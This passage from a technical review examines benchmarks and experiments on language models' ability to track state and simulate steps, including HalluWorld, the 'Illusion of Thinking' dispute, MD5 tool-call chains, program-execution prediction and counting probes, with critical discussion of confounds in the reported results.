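If the trouble is lack of practice, training on transitions should help. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLVR-World*, using the text-game dataset and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. They first trained it to imitate 4,237 correct worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model made predictions, a program checked them, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones.

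| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, reward only for a fully correct state | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, reward designed for the task | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, from the 2024 study | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

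Reinforcement learning raised scores by up to 45 percentage points on test cases where nothing changes, but by less than 10 on cases where something does. Wu and colleagues write that their model rivals GPT-4's overall performance, and the overall scores support this. But those scores also imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would therefore score about 59% without simulating anything, more than the model trained with the simpler reward did.

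The comparison also uses GPT-4's score for listing only the differences. GPT-4 got 59.9% of the changed cases right when it wrote out the whole state, so the small model was further behind than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small model's limited capacity. They also found that adding unchanged cases to the training data improved accuracy on those cases but reduced it on the changed ones. One would expect this if part of the training taught the model how often to answer "no change".

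Training worked much better in other experiments. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that open models trained on transitions reached 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, and 98% in SciWorld, a text world of school science. It also reports that even relatively small models learned these transitions well, so size alone probably doesn't explain the weak result on the text games. Without such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.8% in SciWorld, and 73.1% after seeing three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop whose responses are far less constrained, models scored no higher than the mid-50s even with examples.

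The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the gap between prompted and specially trained models one of the field's most consistent findings. Developers have started to train models for this task at scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. The Qwen team reports that these models predict responses better than leading general models, but it measured this on its own benchmark, which grades predictions against a rubric.

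### HalluWorld

The text games mix many difficulties, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal much about its cause. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, a benchmark from May 2026, tried to separate them. They followed the reference-world definition and counted every false claim as a hallucination. HalluWorld has three domains:

- Gridworlds are small game maps with walls, doors and keys, plus fire, floods, rivers and pressure plates. There are 839 questions on 33 levels.
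- The chess positions come from real puzzles, with extra random legal moves so that the model can't rely on remembered games. There are 350 questions.
- The terminal logs are recordings of an AI agent doing software tasks on a Linux system. There are 529 questions.

Each question belongs to one of five types.

| Type | What it tests | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual | Reading what is visible now | What colour is the ball two squares ahead and one to the right? |
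| Memory | Keeping track of earlier observations | How many black pieces has White captured in this list of moves? |
| Causal | Working out causes and effects | If White plays this move, is the side to move in check? |
| Uncertainty | Noticing that the evidence runs out | What is in a sealed room that nobody has looked into? |
| Compound | Combining several of these | Give a legal move after more than 40 moves, without seeing the board |

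Chess has no uncertainty questions because the visible board always determines the current position. A program computes the correct answers for the gridworlds and chess. For the terminal, a program marks the responses, but a language model wrote the answer key, so the key is less independent.

The error rates below show how little the word "causal" means without the domain.

| Model | Gridworld, perceptual | Gridworld, causal | Chess, perceptual | Chess, causal | Terminal, causal |
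| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| o3, reasoning | 0.3% | 26.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 1.7% | 25.2% | 22.7% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 3.7% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 50.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 10.0% | 29.0% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% |

GPT-5.5 got a quarter of the causal questions wrong in the gridworld and almost none in the other two domains. Liu and colleagues conclude that causal forward simulation is still difficult for leading models. That holds for their gridworld as a whole, but the results on individual levels are more mixed.

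### What went wrong in the gridworld

A level called Flood Room tests pure forward simulation. Water advances by one row per step, and the model must work out which squares will still be passable at a later step. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, while o3 got 43.3% of the questions wrong and o4-mini 33.3%. Yet o3 and the two Claude models have fairly similar averages over all causal levels.

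Another level combines the flood with a fire. The flood reaches the fire at step 4 and puts it out, which briefly opens a way through, but a notice board in the room gives the wrong step. The order of the models reverses on this level: without reasoning mode, Opus 4.6 got 46.7% wrong and Sonnet 4.6 got 56.1% wrong, compared with 30.8% for o3. The Claude models could evidently follow a flood, but this level adds both a second mechanism and a false notice, so the scores don't show which of them caused the errors.

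The most informative levels involve gates. In some, a trigger opens a gate permanently, while in others with the same layout, the gate locks again as soon as the key or weight is gone. These levels can reveal when a model is applying the wrong rule. Kimi K2.6 got 95% and 100% of the questions wrong on two levels where gates lock again. Random guessing would have got more of them right, which suggests that the model either applied a wrong rule consistently or reached the output limit before finishing its answers.

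Liu and colleagues varied whether a notice board in the room explained the rule. On the level where gates stay open, Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of the questions wrong with no board and 42.0% wrong with a board that stated the rule correctly. They take this as one sign that models trust written statements over what they observe directly. Another level with the same layout has a board that states the wrong rule, and comparing all three suggests that their explanation is too simple.

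| Model | No board | Accurate board | False board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 28.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 25.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 36.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| o3, reasoning | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 56.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

A model that simply relied on the board would do better with an accurate board than with none, and worse with a false one. Only o3 fits that pattern. Opus 4.6 did worse with either board, and worst with the accurate one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o did best with the false board, which relying too much on the board would not explain. The boards clearly affected the answers, but the reason is unknown.

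The gridworld tests also confound question type with input format. Every causal level used the same format, which combined a list of objects, a map and earlier observations, while the perceptual levels used a list or a map alone. GPT-5.5's 25.3% and 0.4% therefore come from different formats as well as different questions.

Format can't be the whole explanation for Opus 4.6's errors. In the River Field levels, which use the same combined format, a river carries objects along at a fixed rate and the model must work out where they are after several steps. Without reasoning mode, Opus 4.6 got none of these questions wrong at six steps and 5.0% wrong at nine. GPT-5.5 got 10.0% and 22.9% wrong, so the format could explain more of its errors. HalluWorld files River Field under memory, but working out where the objects have drifted also requires forward simulation, so success there is evidence against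 a general inability to simulate.

In HalluWorld's separate "in-navigation" test, the model received observations one move at a time in a continuing conversation and answered questions along the way. GPT-5.4-mini chose the moves for all the tested models, so the test measured how well they followed the navigation, not how well they navigated. For comparison, Liu and colleagues showed the models the same states without the conversation.

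GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 40.7% with the states alone and 27.4% in the conversation, and its error rate on causal levels fell by 15.8 percentage points. Four other models made significantly fewer errors overall in the conversation, and none of the 12 made significantly more. Averaged over models, errors became slightly less common on causal levels as the conversation went on, but much more common on levels with many rooms. This may be because a model no longer has to guess a gate's rule once the conversation has shown the gate staying open, whereas each new room gives it more to keep track of. These rates aren't comparable with those from the main test, in which GPT-5.5 got 5.0% of all gridworld questions wrong.

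### Why reasoning mode helped in chess and not in the gridworld

In HalluWorld, reasoning mode sometimes reduced causal errors sharply and sometimes raised them, though in theory it should reduce them. Where HalluWorld compares several reasoning settings, "With reasoning" in the table means the medium one.

| Domain and model | Causal errors, no reasoning | Causal errors, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
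| Gridworld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Gridworld, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Gridworld, GPT-5.5 | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| Chess, GPT-5.4-mini | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| Chess, GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| Chess, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Chess, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 48.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 made even more causal errors in the gridworld at its maximum setting (27.1%). Liu and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states instead of relying on what it has observed.

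Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that models know the rules of chess but often have to work out the gridworld's. A model has read the rules of chess many times and the board shows where every piece stands, so it only has to make the move and check which pieces attack which squares. Extra written steps help with that. In the gridworld, if a model wrongly concludes that a gate stays open or that it locks again, more steps only carry the mistake further. This would explain why GPT-5.5 gained so much in chess while its gridworld causal errors stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting. It doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.5 did no better when an accurate notice board gave it the rule.

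*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows more directly how reasoning can help. In one experiment, a model learned which of two files was locked, and a later message said that the lock had switched to the other file. Without written reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B mostly acted on the old information. In 17 cases it tried to move the file that was now locked, and in 4 it tried to move the one that was now unlocked. When it wrote its own reasoning, it tried to move the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. The message was in the model's context in both conditions, but the model mostly needed to reason in writing to work out the new state.

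The Claude results in chess have a different cause, at least in part. Opus 4.6 with reasoning got 22.7% of the questions about the current board wrong, and misreadings like these probably caused some of its errors about the position after a move. The causal part of the chess test also has only 100 questions, so the difference between 50.0% and 48.0% is two questions.

A conflicting description could mislead even the models that did well in chess. When Liu and colleagues kept the correct board but added a one-line text version of the position with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's causal errors rose from 1.0% to 9.0%.

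HalluWorld's comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models have a serious confound. Unless a test specified otherwise, every model got 256 tokens for its answer, and reasoning models got about 16,000 more for intermediate work. In chess, 256 tokens leave little room to redraw the board and check the attacks on each piece. A model without reasoning mode may have failed because it couldn't write enough, in which case the gap between models overstates the difference in their ability. But the token limit can't explain why reasoning mode made the Claude models worse in the gridworld, because that mode gave them more room.

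### Terminal logs and missing evidence

For the terminal questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt 110 software tasks. They chose a small, old model because they wanted long, messy logs with many failures. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions and answers about those logs and rated how answerable and how hard each question was. The researchers kept only questions that scored well on both. The tested models read up to 60,000 characters of log before answering.

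GPT-5.5's causal error rate of 0.9% is one wrong answer among roughly 105 questions. The causal questions mainly test whether a model attributes an outcome to the right cause, and the evidence for that is already in the log, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can predict what a computer will do many steps ahead.

Some of them are "what if" questions, but the answers are usually close to what the log records. In one example, a script crashes because a library doesn't accept a setting named "alpha", and the question is what would have happened if the agent had used "lora_alpha" instead. The answer is that the script would have run. The log contains the error message and shows that removing the setting fixed the crash, so a model that also knows the library's usual setting names needs only one short inference to answer.

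The uncertainty questions were much harder. In the terminal, GPT-5.5 and o3 each got 23.1% of them wrong, Opus 4.6 with reasoning got 39.4% wrong, and Kimi K2.6 got 73.1% wrong. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 got 0.1% of them wrong. Liu and colleagues interpret the terminal result to mean that models give a definite answer about a quarter of the time when the correct one is "cannot determine".

The gridworld makes abstention easy, because it is obvious when nobody has looked into a room and "can't determine" is one of the answer choices. Even GPT-4o got only 0.5% of these questions wrong. To abstain correctly on a long log, a model has to establish that the log lacks the necessary evidence, even though much of it looks relevant. HalluWorld also cut the middle out of logs that exceeded the limit, so the tested model may sometimes have lacked evidence that GPT-5.4 had when it wrote the answer.

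The 23.1% figure needs careful interpretation because both terminal uncertainty questions printed in the paper have the answer "contradicted", not "cannot determine". One asks whether a model's final weights include updates from the training data. The log shows that the script never trained anything, so the right answer is a definite no. Some errors in this category may therefore be ordinary mistakes about the log, or even cases where a model abstained when it should have answered.

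Liu and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning mode makes abstention worse is also doubtful. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of the uncertainty questions right without reasoning, 76.9% at the medium setting and 84.3% at the high one. With about a hundred questions, the drop at the medium setting is about four answers. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better at every reasoning setting than without reasoning. Establishing whether models are overconfident in general would take evidence from far more than one log-reading test.

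GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and answers and checked whether the questions were answerable, so any mistakes it made also affect the marking. Its questions might also favor its successor, GPT-5.5, which had the lowest error rate, although HalluWorld offers no direct evidence of such an advantage.

### Tests of newer models

HalluWorld includes no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Later tests use different tasks, so they can't show whether newer models would do better on the same levels. They do help distinguish cases where the state changes from cases where it doesn't, and difficulty applying a rule from difficulty finding one.

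*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a small software service, such as a bank ledger or a shopping cart, responds after someone edits it. The model is given the service's code, earlier calls with their responses, the edit, and a later call whose response it must predict. In one case, the edit makes a service that limits requests reject any request for an amount of 1. The next request for a different amount then returns a lower count than it would have without the edit, because the rejected request was not counted. To predict that count, the model has to track how the edit changed the service's state.

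A predictor that ignores the alteration and replays the old service gets 75.7% of all responses right, more than any of the four tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. However, it gets none of the altered responses right. On those, the models scored between 54.3% and 61.7% when they could see the correct responses to recent calls, and between 23.2% and 33.2% when they couldn't. As with the "nothing changes" program in the text games, a predictor can score fairly well overall while missing every change.

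*CivWorldBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using game worlds with several competing players. It describes current models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". Its questions cover forecasts, hidden states and the effects of interventions, so answering them takes more than applying a stated rule once.

Language models now have much less trouble predicting a single step when they are given an explicit rule and the whole state. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, such as reflecting a region or moving objects until something blocks them. The models had to return the entire final grid without tools, using up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer. All six could copy the starting grid almost perfectly. After one event, GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right in 95% of the grids.

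That is a demanding standard, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The result suggests that HalluWorld's 25% causal error rate comes more from difficulty finding the right rule, or from conflicting descriptions, than from applying a known rule once. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model and had more room to write. It was also less accurate on long histories than on single events, getting 13% of the grids completely right after 64 events.

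## Controlled experiments on long chains of steps

GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in accuracy on Grid-Bench's longer histories could have several causes. A model may fail over a long chain because it doesn't know which step comes next, carries out a step wrongly, or loses track of where it is. Researchers can't tell from a final score which cause is responsible, so they have done part of the work for the model and checked whether it still fails.

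### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "drive" is 12 and "alone" is -30, the correct replies are 12 and -18. The task needs no plan, because the words arrive in order, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

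Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did this without reasoning mode. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models looked up numbers and added them almost perfectly when they did each task separately, so neither skill was the problem. Accuracy fell slowly when the researchers supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the total, and faster when the model also had to look the numbers up.

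The accuracy of single turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so an old mistake didn't count against later turns. To find out why accuracy fell, they rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. It was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong totals.

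In this second effect, which they call self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in the text. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they are more likely to produce a wrong sum after many wrong sums. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, got worse as the share of errors rose.

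Reasoning mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. They also found that models without reasoning mode improved when they could see only the most recent turns. This works here because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn. It would fail in a game where a door unlocked at turn 3 matters at turn 90.

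Asking the models to check their previous total first helped much less. The Gemma3 models improved early on but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out intermediate steps, no model could handle more than six words, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

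A sum isn't a true chain, however, because the numbers can be added in any order. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can add a whole list at once, so the failures beyond six words come from what the models had learned, not from a limit of the architecture. Another version had the models multiply 2 × 2 matrices, where the order does matter. Without writing out intermediate steps, none could reliably multiply even two.

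### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim about long chains of steps comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

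In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzle grew, although most were far below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and one other puzzle, the models failed at about the same sizes as before.

Shojaee and colleagues found this last result surprising because following an algorithm should take less work than finding one. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models already had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes in carrying it out. If so, giving them the algorithm should make little difference.

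Part of the apparent collapse also comes from how quickly the number of moves grows as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve five disks in 97% of attempts, eight in 77%, ten in 36% and twelve in 2%. Plotted against the number of disks, these results look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

A constant error rate can't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the whole of the shortest solution for ten, while the two largest disks stay where they are. If the model was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves it had got right in the smaller puzzle, so something about the larger puzzle as a whole made the same steps less reliable.

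The comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes the failures to the design of the tests. It credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check its objections independently.

The first concerns output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for twelve disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000, so they couldn't have written out solutions for thirteen or more disks. But most models failed before nine disks, for which the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing a reply in which a model gave that reason. That could explain lists that end too soon but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report where the first errors occurred.

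The second objection is correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test scored every answer as a failure, which makes those results worthless. But the smaller puzzles do have solutions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. It usually broke a rule after about four moves. The same model was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves.

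Chain length doesn't explain that difference. River Crossing requires searching for moves that keep everyone safe, while a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few solutions. Either way, the River Crossing failures may be failures of planning, and the execution argument doesn't cover them.

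Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the rule, though they could have recalled it because the program is a standard exercise. A computer running the program would generate the 32,767 moves. Writing a simulator is a different ability from carrying out its steps, and the puzzle tests measured only the second.

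The evidence still supports the narrow finding that reasoning models from the first half of 2025, working without tools, made mistakes in written solutions short enough to fit easily within their output limits. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The results don't show that later models will have the same limit or that models are generally unable to reason.

### Computing a hash in 196 tool calls

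*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives evidence that models can sometimes keep an exact state over a long chain of steps. Pai and Xian used MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers as its state and updates them in 64 rounds. Its designer intended it to have no structure that would let someone guess or interpolate the digest, so a correct digest for an unfamiliar text is strong evidence that the model computed the rounds.

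The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses about 5.5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers correctly into each call, and rearrange the numbers after each round. The task required 196 calls: two to set up, three for each of the 64 rounds, and two to finish. Nearly all of these calls depended on earlier ones.

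Results varied with the company that ran the model. On Fireworks, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of the digests were correct. Another 71 runs produced none because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. On Groq, two runs produced a digest, both wrong, and 71 produced none.

The success rate on Fireworks is therefore 62% of the runs that produced a digest but 20% of all logged runs. Neither is a clean estimate, since the first leaves out real failures and the second includes runs that the researchers cut short. If mistakes were independent, the two rates would correspond to accuracies of about 99.8% and 99.2% per call. Even the lower figure shows that a fairly small model can copy exact numbers very reliably. The tools did MD5's arithmetic, so these results don't show whether the model can do it.

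In another version, a second copy of gpt-oss-120b replaced the tools. It did each calculation three times, and the majority answer was used. Pai and Xian report that the two copies could compute a digest this way, but give no success rate.

In most failed runs, the model made a mistake rearranging the four numbers, or it skipped or repeated a call. In seven long runs, it went straight from round 39 to round 48, which it never did in a successful run. MD5's rounds come in four blocks of sixteen, and the skipped rounds are the second half of the third block, so the model seems to have lost its place where the procedure repeats.

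The model needed its earlier reasoning to succeed. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and in the successful runs the software sent that text back to it with each new turn. When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning, the model tended to loop or announce a result within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's ordinary replies didn't help. The numbers were still visible in the earlier tool calls, so missing state doesn't explain the failures. The model may have learned in training to use its earlier reasoning only when it appears in the separate channel. The paper gives no run counts for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

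Models did better with less history in the running-total experiment, but not in the MD5 runs, because the history contained different things. In the running-total experiment, the deleted text was a series of old totals, many of them wrong, and the current total was enough to continue. In the MD5 runs, the deleted text was the model's own account of what it was doing, partway through a procedure with many similar rounds.

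### Predicting what real programs do

Running a computer program is also forward simulation. The state is the values of the variables and the current position in the code, and each line of code is a step. A standard test, CRUXEval, has 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. The model is given a function and must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that would produce a given output.

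In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) extended this to longer runs. Their October 2026 benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two are about the values of certain variables in the longer run, at a point inside a loop or just after it. The models couldn't run code or use other tools.

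One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps three numbers, a, b and total, which all start at 0. For each character, it does the following:

- If the character is 0, the new a is 1 and the new b is the old a plus the old b.
- If the character is 1, the new a is the old b and the new b is the old a plus 1.
- In both cases, it adds the new b to the total.

The short question uses the string 00110.

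| Step | Character | a | b | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. In the long question, the string is 01 repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 steps. Working through the first few steps shows that the odd ones add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on to the total, while each even one adds 2. After m pairs of characters, the total is therefore m(m + 1), so the correct output is 501 × 502 = 251,502. The question about the inside of the loop is about the state after 501 steps, which is 250 pairs plus one odd step. The pairs give 62,750 and the last step adds 500, so the total is 63,250.

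A model that uses this shortcut can answer without doing the 1,002 steps, but it still has to count the pairs correctly and account for whether the program stops before or after a given step. As Chen and colleagues note, accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the shortcut.

The table gives their results for the responses that the models completed.

| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
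| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
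| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. "Off" was the provider's minimal setting, so the model may still have reasoned a little. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B predicted about one in eight outputs but no intermediate states. Some outputs may be short enough to guess, but an intermediate state is much harder to guess because it contains several exact values.

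In the Python cases, Chen and colleagues compared each model's output predictions for a short and a long run of the same program. With high reasoning, a model was right on the short run and wrong on the long one in 339 of 1,372 pairs, and the reverse happened in only 26. Longer runs were harder, but this doesn't prove that length was the cause. A different input can also send a program down other branches, produce larger numbers and make the answer longer. The state questions also use altered code and a stricter answer format.

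They also tested whether errors depend on cumulative state load, which is the amount of data a program holds at each step, added up over the whole run. After they adjusted for the kind of question, the model, the run length and the largest amount of data held at once, doubling the load multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.01). This is no evidence that load adds to the difficulty, but the measures are so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects well. The alternating string also shows why a long run can be easier than it looks.

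Every model failed all or nearly all of the questions in one part of the benchmark, which used 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for networks. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, all about final outputs, and the other six settings answered none correctly. One routine is little evidence about library code in general, but these results show that a model can have a high average score and still fail nearly every question about some programs.

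Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial relevant to the Apple dispute. They took 12 hard programs and told GPT-5.6 Sol a useful fact about each one, such as a formula that relates one step to the next. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the fact and 24 without. When it also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. In some answers, the model stated the formula correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied a value. The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its results are consistent with the earlier finding that knowing the rule isn't enough.

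### Training on records of program runs

Ordinary training text contains a lot of code but few records of what happens when that code runs. In 2025 Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on such records. Each record, called an execution trace, alternates between the line that the program runs and the values of the variables afterwards. If x is 3 and the program runs y = x + 1, the trace gives that line and then records that y is 4. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traces came from more than 120 million functions, along with software projects and contest solutions.

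This training helps a lot with the task it resembles. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's own comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, in which adding Python traces to the training raised accuracy at predicting program outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. It did not measurably improve the models' ability to fix bugs in real software, as tested by SWE-bench Verified, where the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

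*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the full-size model still fails. The model predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Only 0.8% of cases failed because the trace exceeded the 8,000-token limit, but the functions in this test are short. A program with a long loop can use up the limit even if the model makes no mistakes, because the trace records every step.

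Rahmani nested simple functions, so that each one worked on the result of the last, to separate the effect of data type from the effect of chain length. With numbers, lists and other non-string data, the model got all 70 examples right at five functions deep. With strings, it got 75% right at two functions deep and 25% at five, even though it had averaged 95.3% on the same string functions one at a time. If it had made independent mistakes at that single-function rate, it would have got about 79% right at five deep.

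Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization. The pair of characters "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters belong to different tokens, so the model may fail to find the pair there. Each function can change how the next string breaks into tokens, which would explain why errors build up much faster than expected from the single-function scores.

For long chains, Rahmani used a Python version of the five-cup problem, with five variables and lines that reshuffle their values. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. When it failed, it had usually written down the wrong next line, sometimes one that didn't appear in the program, and then correctly worked out the consequences of that line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps.

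Theory already implied that a transformer can follow five cups if it writes out each arrangement. The experiment shows that a trained model can do this quite well, and that its weak point is copying the next instruction from a program it can see, which seems easier. The program's lines look alike, as do the rounds of MD5, and in both experiments the model lost track of where it was in the sequence.

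Beck and colleagues, mostly from the Meta group that built Code World Model, trained models to move through a program as programmers do with a debugger. Such a model can save a lot of text by jumping straight to a chosen line or to the end of a function. Their 32-billion-parameter version was over 90% accurate on both single steps and jumps, and it scored 83.2% at predicting outputs on CRUXEval. But when a model jumps over a thousand rounds of a loop, it has no written steps to rely on, so it needs a shortcut or has to do the work within the network.

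### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used a long chain of steps that requires little more than keeping one's place. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The state is a single number, and the transition rule adds one. They tested each model at increasing lengths and defined its counting capacity as the length beyond which exact answers are no longer the majority.

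The study tested 205 models, some both with and without reasoning. Where a limit could be located, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

In these tests, accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only about a tenth as long as the capacity. Most models had made only isolated mistakes before this drop. Such a sharp fall doesn't fit a pattern of small independent mistakes. With a constant error rate per item, the length at which a model is right 20% of the time would be about seven times the length at which it is right 80% of the time.

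Many of the wrong answers were off by a few items, while others were round numbers or were off by exactly 100. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. These answers look as precise as correct ones, and their last two digits are right.

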